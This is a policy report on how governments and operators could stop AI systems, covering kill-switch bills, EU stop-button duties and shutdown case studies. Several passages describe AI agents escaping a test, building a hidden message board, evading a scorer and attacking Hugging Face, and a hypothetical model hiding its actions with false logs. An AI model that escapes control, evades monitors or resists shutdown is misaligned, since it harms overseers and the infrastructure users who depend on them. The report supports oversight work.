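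The Kill Switch bill may cover some unreleased models but not others. It applies only to companies that offer covered technology to third parties and earn money from it. A developer with a popular chatbot meets both conditions, so the bill could plausibly reach its unreleased models too. A well-funded laboratory that had never sold anything would fall outside the bill, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

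System C falls outside all or nearly all of the narrower definitions. It costs too little for the Kill Switch bill and uses too little compute for the FRONTIER Act. It exceeds the European Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but the Commission's test also looks for text, speech, image or video output, and System C produces DNA sequences. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that a model with many uses in biology is general-purpose. An official worried about biological weapons therefore probably can't rely on any of these definitions to settle whether System C is covered.

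If System D resembles Qwen3-4B, it meets both parts of the Commission's test, so EU law treats it as a general-purpose model despite its small size. None of the American bills cover it. The EU's wider definition doesn't make the downloaded copy easier to stop.

### Who could give the order, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The table largely supports their objection about what would be shut off. Each proposal is clear enough about who decides, but they don't all name the same department. Homeland Security would decide under the Kill Switch bill and Commerce under the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE proposals. If Congress passed the Kill Switch bill and one of the others unchanged,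 one department could restrict a model that the other had decided to leave running.

The triggers differ more than the thresholds do. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can give an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The bill also counts interference with an instruction to shut the model down, concealment of its actions from a monitor, and pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. These need not have hurt anyone, so the Secretary could act on an early warning, which is a better way to handle an AI that copies itself than waiting for deaths or major damage.

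They may be too easy to meet, since a capable model might conceal some trivial action fairly often. The bill's only limits are that the response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and that there is an exception for conduct during structured tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If an agent broke out of a test and attacked another company, its developer might argue that the exception applied. The better reading is that it does not, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agent would have left.

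The FRONTIER Act's July text would instead require the Secretary of Commerce to find a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This threshold for harm is higher, but the harm does not have to occur first.

The bills also treat deliberate misuse differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can create a catastrophic risk by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and NC12 covers harm that an AI system contributes to "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". The Kill Switch bill focuses on a model that does something its developer or operator did not intend. If a criminal used a model to black out a city, the model would be doing what its user wanted, so the bill might not apply. The government could reply that the developer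 never intended the blackout, and it might well win, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to dispute this. Petitioning the Secretary for reconsideration would not suspend the shutdown order, and defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

None of these American bills has become law. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They could then correct "10✖26" and let the regulator lower the threshold as well as raise it.

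## What does the law require of AI built into infrastructure when it has to be stopped?

The American bills on frontier models don't cover AI as small as a waterworks' pump controller, but other laws regulate AI by the job it does. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of some infrastructure systems to build in a way to stop the AI. Montana considered a similar requirement and dropped it. South Korea lets officials demand an emergency shutdown but doesn't require anyone to prepare for one.

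### Which infrastructure systems the EU treats as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI. Point 2 covers safety components that help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the organisation using the system must also be a "critical entity" that its government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another.

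Most disputes will probably be about the term "safety component", which the EU narrowed in July 2026. Under a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider (roughly, the company that supplies it under its own name) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task does not qualify. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second test in the Commission's guidance, under which a system with no safety purpose still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

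System A, the demand forecaster, is almost certainly outside the category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, excludes demand forecasting for grid optimisation because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances at intervals such as 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in this model could affect grid stability, but considers the link to any harm too indirect.

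System B, the pump controller, may or may not count as high-risk. It resembles two of the Commission's high-risk examples, an AI pressure sensor for water supply and a system that adjusts traffic lights. But if the provider sells it purely to save electricity, it looks like the optimisation and automation that the July recital excludes. It might still qualify under the second route, because running the pumps too hard can burst a main. If the provider also intends it to keep the pressure within safe limits, it very likely qualifies.

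System E, the control-room assistant, falls between two examples that are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution or shutdown procedures, but not if it only flags anomalies for a human operator to check. An assistant that summarises alarms and suggests the next step seems closer to the high-risk example. Having a person approve each suggestion wouldn't by itself take the assistant out of that category, because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The draft also treats linked systems as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a forecaster built into such an assistant could become part of a high-risk system.

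All of these answers are provisional. The Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) in May 2026, before the July amendment. It acknowledges in them that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The stop button and the safe state

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then come to a halt "in a safe state". Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one.

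For System B, a button that cut power to the controller might leave the pumps at their last speed or stop them. The sensible reading of the Act is that the controller should hand over to a fixed speed or to staff, so that water keeps flowing. System E is easier to stop, since the control room can close the connection and use its written procedures. The Act allows providers to make a system robust through redundancy, such as backup plans, but it doesn't clearly require a fallback for either system.

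No public authority can directly shut the system down. If the company using the system has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. That authority can order a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system already in use. But it must first evaluate the system, and it can allow up to 15 working days for the correction. This process is reasonable for a batch of faulty controllers but far too slow for an emergency.

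None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installs a pump controller in 2026 might therefore run it for decades without the Act requiring a stop function, though the company can still ask for one in the purchase contract.

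### Montana's missing shutdown duty

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have gone further than the EU. It would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a plan for operating without it. This would have covered System B and made the fallback compulsory.

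Legislators removed these duties before the bill became law in April 2025. The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns", which could mislead readers who don't check the text.

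Even the policy is required only for "critical" AI, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision". The act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether setting a pump's speed counts. System E is probably exempt, because the act excludes tools that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language if an acceptable-use policy forbids unlawful content. Montana may therefore require a policy for the small pump model but nothing for the frontier model advising a control room.

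The rest of the act could make a state shutdown order harder to defend in court. It requires state and local restrictions on lawful computing that infringe rights to property or free expression to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final text lists having a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, and a court would very likely accept that stopping a rogue AI is a compelling interest. Montana would find it much harder to show that an order was narrowly tailored if the order also stopped the waterworks' pump controllers. The act does not override federal law.

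### Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. Article 60, which Perez reproduces, lets the head of any central government agency request one from anyone who develops, uses or provides services with "intelligent information technology". The shutdown must be necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

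Article 60 sets no threshold for computing power or generality, so it could plausibly cover Systems A, B and E. But a water utility might well have good cause to refuse if stopping its controller would endanger more people than leaving it on.

The main weakness is that companies don't have to prepare for a shutdown. The Minister of Science and ICT can publish minimum safety measures, including emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. An agency could therefore demand a shutdown from a company that had never built the means to carry it out. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement emergency shutdown. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government could meet an actual emergency without a dedicated body.

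### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean framework acts, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian requirement has little to do with emergencies. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output. Only the EU AI Act, Korea's 2020 act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation.

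Such rules are somewhat less rare than the figure of seven in forty suggests, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Counting those thirteen as one entry would make it seven in 28.

More important for infrastructure, Perez left out laws about existing activities that now involve AI. Texas's transport code, for example, requires officials to suspend, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't safe to operate. Water and electricity law may give officials similar powers over equipment, whatever software runs it.

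### What stopped AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the remaining 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether it could feasibly have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements through personal review and rules fixed in advance, and decided any that remained in the direction that counted against the study's thesis. AI was central in 1,213 incidents.

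| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body stopped the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical safeguard stopped it in real time | 32 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because legal authority was missing | 506 |
| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 |

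Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Overall, the authority to stop it was missing four times as often as the technology, but the pattern reverses for the kinds of harm that matter most in infrastructure. Where a stop was possible but absent, the technology was missing in 51 of 64 incidents of physical harm and in 30 of 35 incidents involving agentic systems.

This doesn't mean utilities can't switch off their controllers. Perez's examples of missing technology are a Tesla whose cameras didn't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and a security robot that ran into a child. Both needed a better way to detect danger in time, which is a different problem from lacking an off switch. The 51 physical cases include 18 chatbots and other conversational systems, 15 vehicles and 9 robots, so few can resemble a waterworks.

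The coding behind these counts is also somewhat uncertain. In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and had to correct five. One rule automatically classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. If the 78 disputed cases settled by that rule were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 68%.

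The 80% figure is also not the probability that a future shutdown would fail. The database records things that went wrong, so an operator who quietly stops a system before it does harm is unlikely to appear in it. And many of the harms ended too quickly for any official to intervene.

### Who can order infrastructure AI to stop

The American frontier bills would let a designated official order an emergency shutdown, but they don't cover Systems A and B. The EU's high-risk rules may require System B to have a stop function, but they don't let any official order all such systems to stop at once.

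Some laws don't fit this pattern. Korean officials could order narrow systems to stop, but Korea doesn't require those systems to have a way to be stopped. After a serious incident, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system, and lets a state agency require a suspension. The British amendment NC12 would let a minister stop System A in an emergency. Montana's enacted law provides for neither a stop function nor an official who can order its use.

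No official has the power to stop every infrastructure system at once, but this may not be a serious defect, since forecasting systems and pump controllers are rarely the source of the danger. A more useful power would let an official order utilities to disconnect their equipment from outside networks, or to stop running a specific software release that a rogue model had altered. The EU's recall procedure could eventually deal with the altered release, but none of these AI laws clearly authorizes an order to disconnect.

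Perez proposes an emergency power over computing providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would specify the agentic activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and expire unless officials showed that it was still necessary. An order could cut off System F's agents while leaving System B running. The utility would still have to cancel any direct account it had given one of those agents on its pump controller.

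## Can a shutdown stop one model without stopping everything around it?

An order that targets only System F's agents can still stop the grid operator's forecasts if the person carrying it out can only shut down the whole building where both run. The most precise tools mostly belong to the companies that run the models. Without their cooperation, officials are left with cruder ones, such as cutting the power.

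### Seven places to intervene

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several "intervention levels" at which someone could stop an AI, from the hardware up to the software through which it acts. Each level has at least one owner, defined as whoever has technical control of the switch, who may not be the developer. Each level also allows both narrow and blunt actions. On a network, for example, responders could block one address or disconnect a great many.

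The table below applies seven levels to the six example systems. It assumes a difficult but plausible case in which four of them share a building. System F's agents run there on the same hosted model as System E, the control-room assistant. Two other tenants rent servers in the building, the cloud company that runs System A, the demand forecaster, and a tenant that offers System C, the genetic design model, to researchers. System B runs at the waterworks, and System D runs on a machine on someone's desk.

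| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action and what stops | Blunt action and what stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The company hosting the model | Cancel the agents' accounts: F | Cancel every account on the model: E and F |
| Model service | The developer or a cloud company | Withdraw one model: E and F | Withdraw all the company's models: E, F and its other products |
| Software around the agent | The developer, or a customer who built the agent | Stop F's agent program: F | Block all agent programs on the service: F and other customers' agents |
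| Network | The data centre's operator and internet providers | Block F's addresses: F loses outside contact | Disconnect the building: A, C, E and F lose outside contact |
| Chip | The data centre's operator or a cloud company | Switch off F's chips: F, and E if it shares them | Switch off every AI chip: C, E, F, and A if it uses one |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Close one hall: F and whatever shares the hall | Close the building: A, C, E and F |
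| Power supply | The electricity utility or grid operator | Cut off the building: A, C, E and F, once backup power ends | Cut off the region: all six, once backup power ends |

System D, a downloaded model, stops only if its owner turns it off or the whole region loses power. It is therefore the hardest of the six to stop precisely, even though it is one of the smallest.

Cancelling an account affects the fewest other users, but an agent that has created its own credentials may keep running under another name. The software around an agent, often called a harness, gives the model tasks, carries out its commands and returns the results. Stopping the harness would leave the model able to answer questions, so System E could stay up. This is useful if somebody set up the agents incorrectly. If the model itself is faulty, withdrawing it is better, since the control room has to give up the assistant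 anyway.

Unlike the other shutdown methods, a network cut leaves the agents running. They can't reach a power station or a bank from inside a disconnected building, but they can keep looking for a connection that the engineers missed. The forecasting model also keeps running, but it can't receive weather data or send out forecasts, so it is useless to the grid operator.

Barnett and colleagues list kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as possible chip-level controls. Limiting the connections could separate large models from small ones without anyone classifying them. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so its chips must constantly exchange data, and slow connections would slow it severely. A demand forecaster fits on a single chip and would hardly be affected. A copy of System D might fit on one too, so this method would miss small language models. Barnett and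 colleagues also mention classifying a data centre's work from external measurements, which could help an operator find the right chips.

Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to look for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident. To find it, officials need to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how to contact them. Someone must also check afterwards that the action worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or restricting access to the model may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its host noticing may require several broader measures and much more coordination.

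### Why the waterworks keeps its controller and the grid operator loses its forecaster

System B's sensors, controller and pumps are all inside the plant. If officials closed every data centre in the country, the controller would keep working as long as the plant had electricity.

System A depends on a network to receive weather figures and meter readings from elsewhere and to send its forecasts to a control room that may be hundreds of kilometres away. If its building closes, the grid operator has to use the fallback forecast or start a copy of the system in another data centre.

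Some on-site systems still depend on outside servers. A pump controller might check its licence with the manufacturer's server every morning, or get its targets from a scheduling program in the cloud. The utility can test for this by disconnecting the plant from the internet for a day, with staff ready to take over the pumps.

### What a cloud region supports

An accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 shows some of what can fail when a cloud company's data centres go down. DW's *Outage at Amazon cloud service unit causes major disruption* (2025) calls AWS the world's largest cloud provider. The fault was in AWS's Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres that the company runs as a unit.

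According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 pm the next day. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Two automated programs were updating the records that computers use to find the database. One was delayed and wrote an old version over a newer one. The other then deleted the old version during a routine clean-up, which left the record empty, so nothing could connect to the database through its usual address.

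The AWS outage hit over 1,000 companies, including Lloyds and Halifax banks, Snapchat and Reddit, according to The Star's *What caused the AWS outage* (2025). Saudi Gazette's *Amazon services showing 'signs of recovery' after Snapchat and banks among sites* (2025) also lists Britain's National Rail and its tax authority, HMRC. TechCentral.ie published a list from the outage-tracking site Downdetector that includes the telecoms companies BT and EE. TechRound reports that the chief executive of Perplexity, an AI company, said its system was down because of AWS. Closing the AWS region to stop an AI service like Perplexity's could have interrupted banking and tax services too.

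Computers that customers had already started in the region kept running, but customers had difficulty starting new ones for much of the outage. System A might have worked all night if it ran continuously on one rented machine and didn't need the database. If it started a new machine for each forecast, which is a common way to save money, it could have failed for hours. The grid operator's engineers may not know which setup they have until they check.

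Some effects reached other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't use certain credentials to run queries anywhere in the world, because the software checked those credentials in Virginia. A grid operator with a spare copy of its forecasting model in another region would therefore need to make sure the copy could start without relying on the first region.

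The recovery suggests that a mistaken shutdown could be slow to reverse. Engineers repaired the database's address records by 2:25 am, less than three hours after the fault began. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-establish contact with a huge number of them at once. It fell behind, queued more work and stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and full recovery took almost twelve more hours.

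An order to close one building would usually affect fewer customers than this outage did, since AWS spreads a region over several separate sites. But it would disrupt customers who rely on that building more severely, because it would also switch off the machines that kept running in October.

### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough, though they may think of this option first when nobody can or will stop the software. The paper places cutting power last in a sequence of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data centre's operator, and forced disconnection from the network.

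According to the paper, a power cut would be most useful in a middle-range emergency. In a catastrophe that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly override legal obstacles. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a frontier model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, where companies rent space for computing equipment. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and gives the firm false logs to hide this. The original developer can't switch the model off because it doesn't control the retrained version or the hardware.

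The colocation building also makes it hard to shut down only the firm's machines, because a power cut would affect the other tenants too. The building's operator could switch off just those machines, but Colgan and colleagues warn that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but it would take time.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup generation on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The hardware is hard to find because a rogue agent doesn't need a site as large and visible as the one where its model was trained. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility, or for a computing site that endangers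 people thousands of miles away. The agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court ordered the disconnection. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it.

The evidence on backup power is strong, because large numbers of data centres have already switched to it without warning. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data centres dropped off the grid, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The data centres' own controls, not the utility, had moved them to backup supplies, in which batteries or flywheels take over at once and keep the computers running until diesel generators start. Some sites switch to backup if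 they detect about three voltage dips within a minute, and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

In a larger event on 22 July 2026, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup generators after a single line failed, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. A utility that deliberately cut off a data centre would probably trigger the same switch. The generators would then power both System A and System F until the fuel ran out or somebody shut them off. The grid operator could use that time to move its forecaster, but System F's agents could also use it to escape.

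Cutting off many data centres at once could also disturb the grid that supplies the waterworks. When a large amount of demand disappears, voltage and frequency rise, which can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. In July 2026 PJM had to reduce generation quickly and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, without significant effects on reliability. Losing every large data centre in Virginia could be harder for the grid to absorb. Officials should therefore warn the grid operator first and, if there is time, disconnect the sites in stages. They should follow the same steps when reconnecting them, because NERC warns that large loads can cause trouble if they return in an uncontrolled way. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI and infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. A disturbance in one can therefore affect the other.

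Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The British amendment on data-centre shutdowns does better on this point. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would make operators install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

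The US government tried a much narrower stop in June 2026, aimed at particular users of two models. Perez recounts that Anthropic had released its most capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use from 9 June, was the same model behind classifiers, programs that sorted requests and sent those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

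On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

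Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to the headline of an Axios story that Perez cites. It could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An American utility with only American staff would have lost access too. The government loosened the restrictions in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass.

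The order targeted the two models precisely and had no direct effect on forecasters or pump controllers that didn't use them. But it was far too broad as a way to stop foreign nationals from using the models, because the host lacked the information to carry it out as written. An order that exempted hospitals or water companies would have the same problem unless the host already knew which customers to exempt.

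The eventual solution was also narrower than the withdrawal. Blocking the bypass addressed the weakness the government had complained about and left the model available for other work. But Anthropic had to build the new classifier, and Fable 5 was unavailable to the general public for nineteen days. To avoid a complete withdrawal, a host needs narrower controls ready before an order arrives.

### The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026

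The following month, responders had to act before anyone could tell them which model to stop. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They broke out to the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer.

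About 700 of the agents joined an attack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not steal the answers. An early account had described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective, so anyone relying on it would have looked for one agent to switch off.

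Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The stop was about as precise as one can be, because a company can defend its own systems without interrupting anyone else's. But this kind of stop protects only the company that makes it. Hugging Face could not have stopped the agents from going on to attack a grid operator.

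During those four days, an official who wanted to stop the agents at their source would not have known which model to shut down. The official could only have waited or ordered several frontier developers to stop at once, which would have cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the attack. Better records of what each developer's agents were doing could have shortened the search. Once the source was known, OpenAI could have stopped the test and left its public services running.

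In June, one company withdrew two of its own models to comply with an order, and in July, one victim protected its own network. Neither case tested a stop across a whole society. Nobody had to reach dozens of owners at once, find copies on unknown computers or decide whether a waterworks could stay on. Neither stop used a law written for AI emergencies or involved closing a data centre.

AI also helped to end the July attack. OpenAI's account, which Perez quotes, credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping it. An order to stop all AI agents would have covered Hugging Face's agents too, and the company might have shut them down before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source of the attack. Axios reports that OpenAI's new safeguards also rely on one AI system to monitor the reasoning of others, and that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures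 for severe issues". A broad order should therefore leave such monitors running at least until the agents they watch have stopped.

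## Are frontier models becoming part of infrastructure themselves?

An order that stops only frontier models will still disrupt a power grid if the people in its control room rely on one. System E, the control-room assistant, poses this risk, and the harm from such an order depends partly on how common these systems are. Infrastructure companies have begun to use general-purpose models in their offices, and some are trying them in or near control rooms. There is much less evidence that these models operate equipment. Even a model that only advises people can be hard to remove. In 2026 the US Defense Department took about seven months to remove Claude, Anthropic's frontier model, from its systems.

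### Four degrees of use

What happens when a model suddenly stops depends on the job it was doing. Four degrees of use cover most cases:

- Answering staff questions. A technician asks which page of a manual covers a certain valve, and the model finds it. Without the model, the technician searches by hand.
- Writing code and settings. The model drafts a control program or a list of alarm limits, and an engineer checks and installs it. The installed work stays in place when the model stops, so the equipment carries on.
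- Recommending actions to an operator. The model suggests reducing the load on a power line, and a person decides whether to do it. A stop takes the advice away, possibly in the middle of a storm.
- Acting on equipment directly. The model's output opens a breaker or changes a pump's speed without anyone's approval. If the model stops, something else has to take over at once.

A model used as a programming tool can also have direct control over infrastructure. An engineer who lets a coding agent install its own changes has given it that control, even if the company still calls it a programming tool.

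An operator also can't tell from the degree of use what kind of model is involved. System B, the pump controller, acts directly on equipment but is tiny. An order to shut down frontier models disrupts infrastructure only where a frontier model does the work, so an operator needs to know both what the job is and what kind of model does it.

### What operators use, and for what

Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear plant, has had generative AI on site since November 2024, when its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced a deal with the start-up Atomic Canyon. Staff use the tool to find passages in the plant's technical and regulatory documents. It runs on hardware at the plant, and its search models are small and trained on nuclear records. This is the first degree of use, and withdrawing frontier models would not necessarily affect the tool.

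In July 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, was preparing to try Genie, a generative AI program that reads equipment outage reports and picks out what the control room needs. That job lies between answering questions and recommending actions. A supplier could swap the language model inside such a program without changing what operators see, so the product's name doesn't show whether it depends on a frontier model.

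China's two big grid companies have their own models. State Grid announced Guangming, a large model for the power industry, in December 2024, and China Southern Power Grid has a family of models called MegaWatt. The companies describe uses from customer service to support for dispatchers, the staff who balance supply and demand. The language models are general-purpose models adapted to electricity work, but MegaWatt also includes narrow image-recognition models that look for defects on power lines. Company publicity is weak evidence of how much dispatchers rely on the models, and it doesn't show that a language model operates any switch without a person's approval.

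In some American hospitals, OpenAI's models draft replies to patients' messages through the records software Epic, and a doctor or nurse edits each draft. Without the drafts, staff would spend more time writing replies, but no equipment would switch off.

Officials and reporters have disclosed more about the US military's use of frontier models than about any power company's, though the military is not a utility. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes two separate arrangements. One is GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to government versions of frontier models for unclassified work. One official complained that staff could not use it to build agents or connect it to an inbox, which keeps it close to the first degree.

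Claude had a larger role on classified systems. A source told CBS News that its main task was sifting and summarising large numbers of intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). It also helped analysts identify potential targets in satellite and drone images, according to a BBC investigation summarised in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Helping to identify targets comes close to the third degree, recommending actions.

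The best-documented case of the second degree, writing code, comes from outside infrastructure. IANS reports in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) that Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. A control-software vendor using Cursor could therefore have shipped code from a Chinese general-purpose model without knowing it.

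| Degree | Example | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Document search at Diablo Canyon | Small search models |
| Answering questions | The Pentagon's GenAI.mil | Frontier models |
| Writing code | Anysphere's Composer 2 | General-purpose, built on a Chinese model |
| Recommending actions | Support for dispatchers at Chinese grid companies | General-purpose, adapted to electricity |
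| Recommending actions | Claude in military intelligence work | Frontier model |
| Acting on equipment | Fault detection and load balancing in industrial controllers | Narrow models |

The last row rests on guidance from government cyber agencies, which describes what such controllers can do but doesn't count how many do it.

### What the cyber agencies advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice to infrastructure operators.

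CISA and ASD's ACSC sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Level 0 is sensors and the devices that move things, level 1 is local controllers, level 2 is the screens and software that supervise one process, and level 3 is the systems that supervise a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business networks. The agencies say predictive machine learning is typically found at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small, pre-trained models to spot faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

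This fits the broad distinction between narrow models used with machinery and general models used in the office. But the agencies' examples include potential uses as well as established ones, so the table of levels can't be read as a survey of current use. The agencies also allow for AI at level 3 that gives recommendations to operators, and they don't rule out using a language model for this.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because such models can invent a plausible but false answer. "Safety" here means physical safety, such as not bursting a pipe or exposing workers to chemicals.

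System E could formally comply with that advice, since it only summarises alarms and suggests next steps. But a summary that leaves out the one important alarm could influence a safety decision as much as an explicit instruction would. The agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

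Other parts of the advice apply directly to a shutdown. Operators should list their AI components and whatever depends on them, and should be able to return any AI-assisted process to conventional automation or manual control. They should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Vendor contracts should specify when AI features can be turned off and leave that control with the operator. An operator who had done all this would know within minutes what a shutdown would affect.

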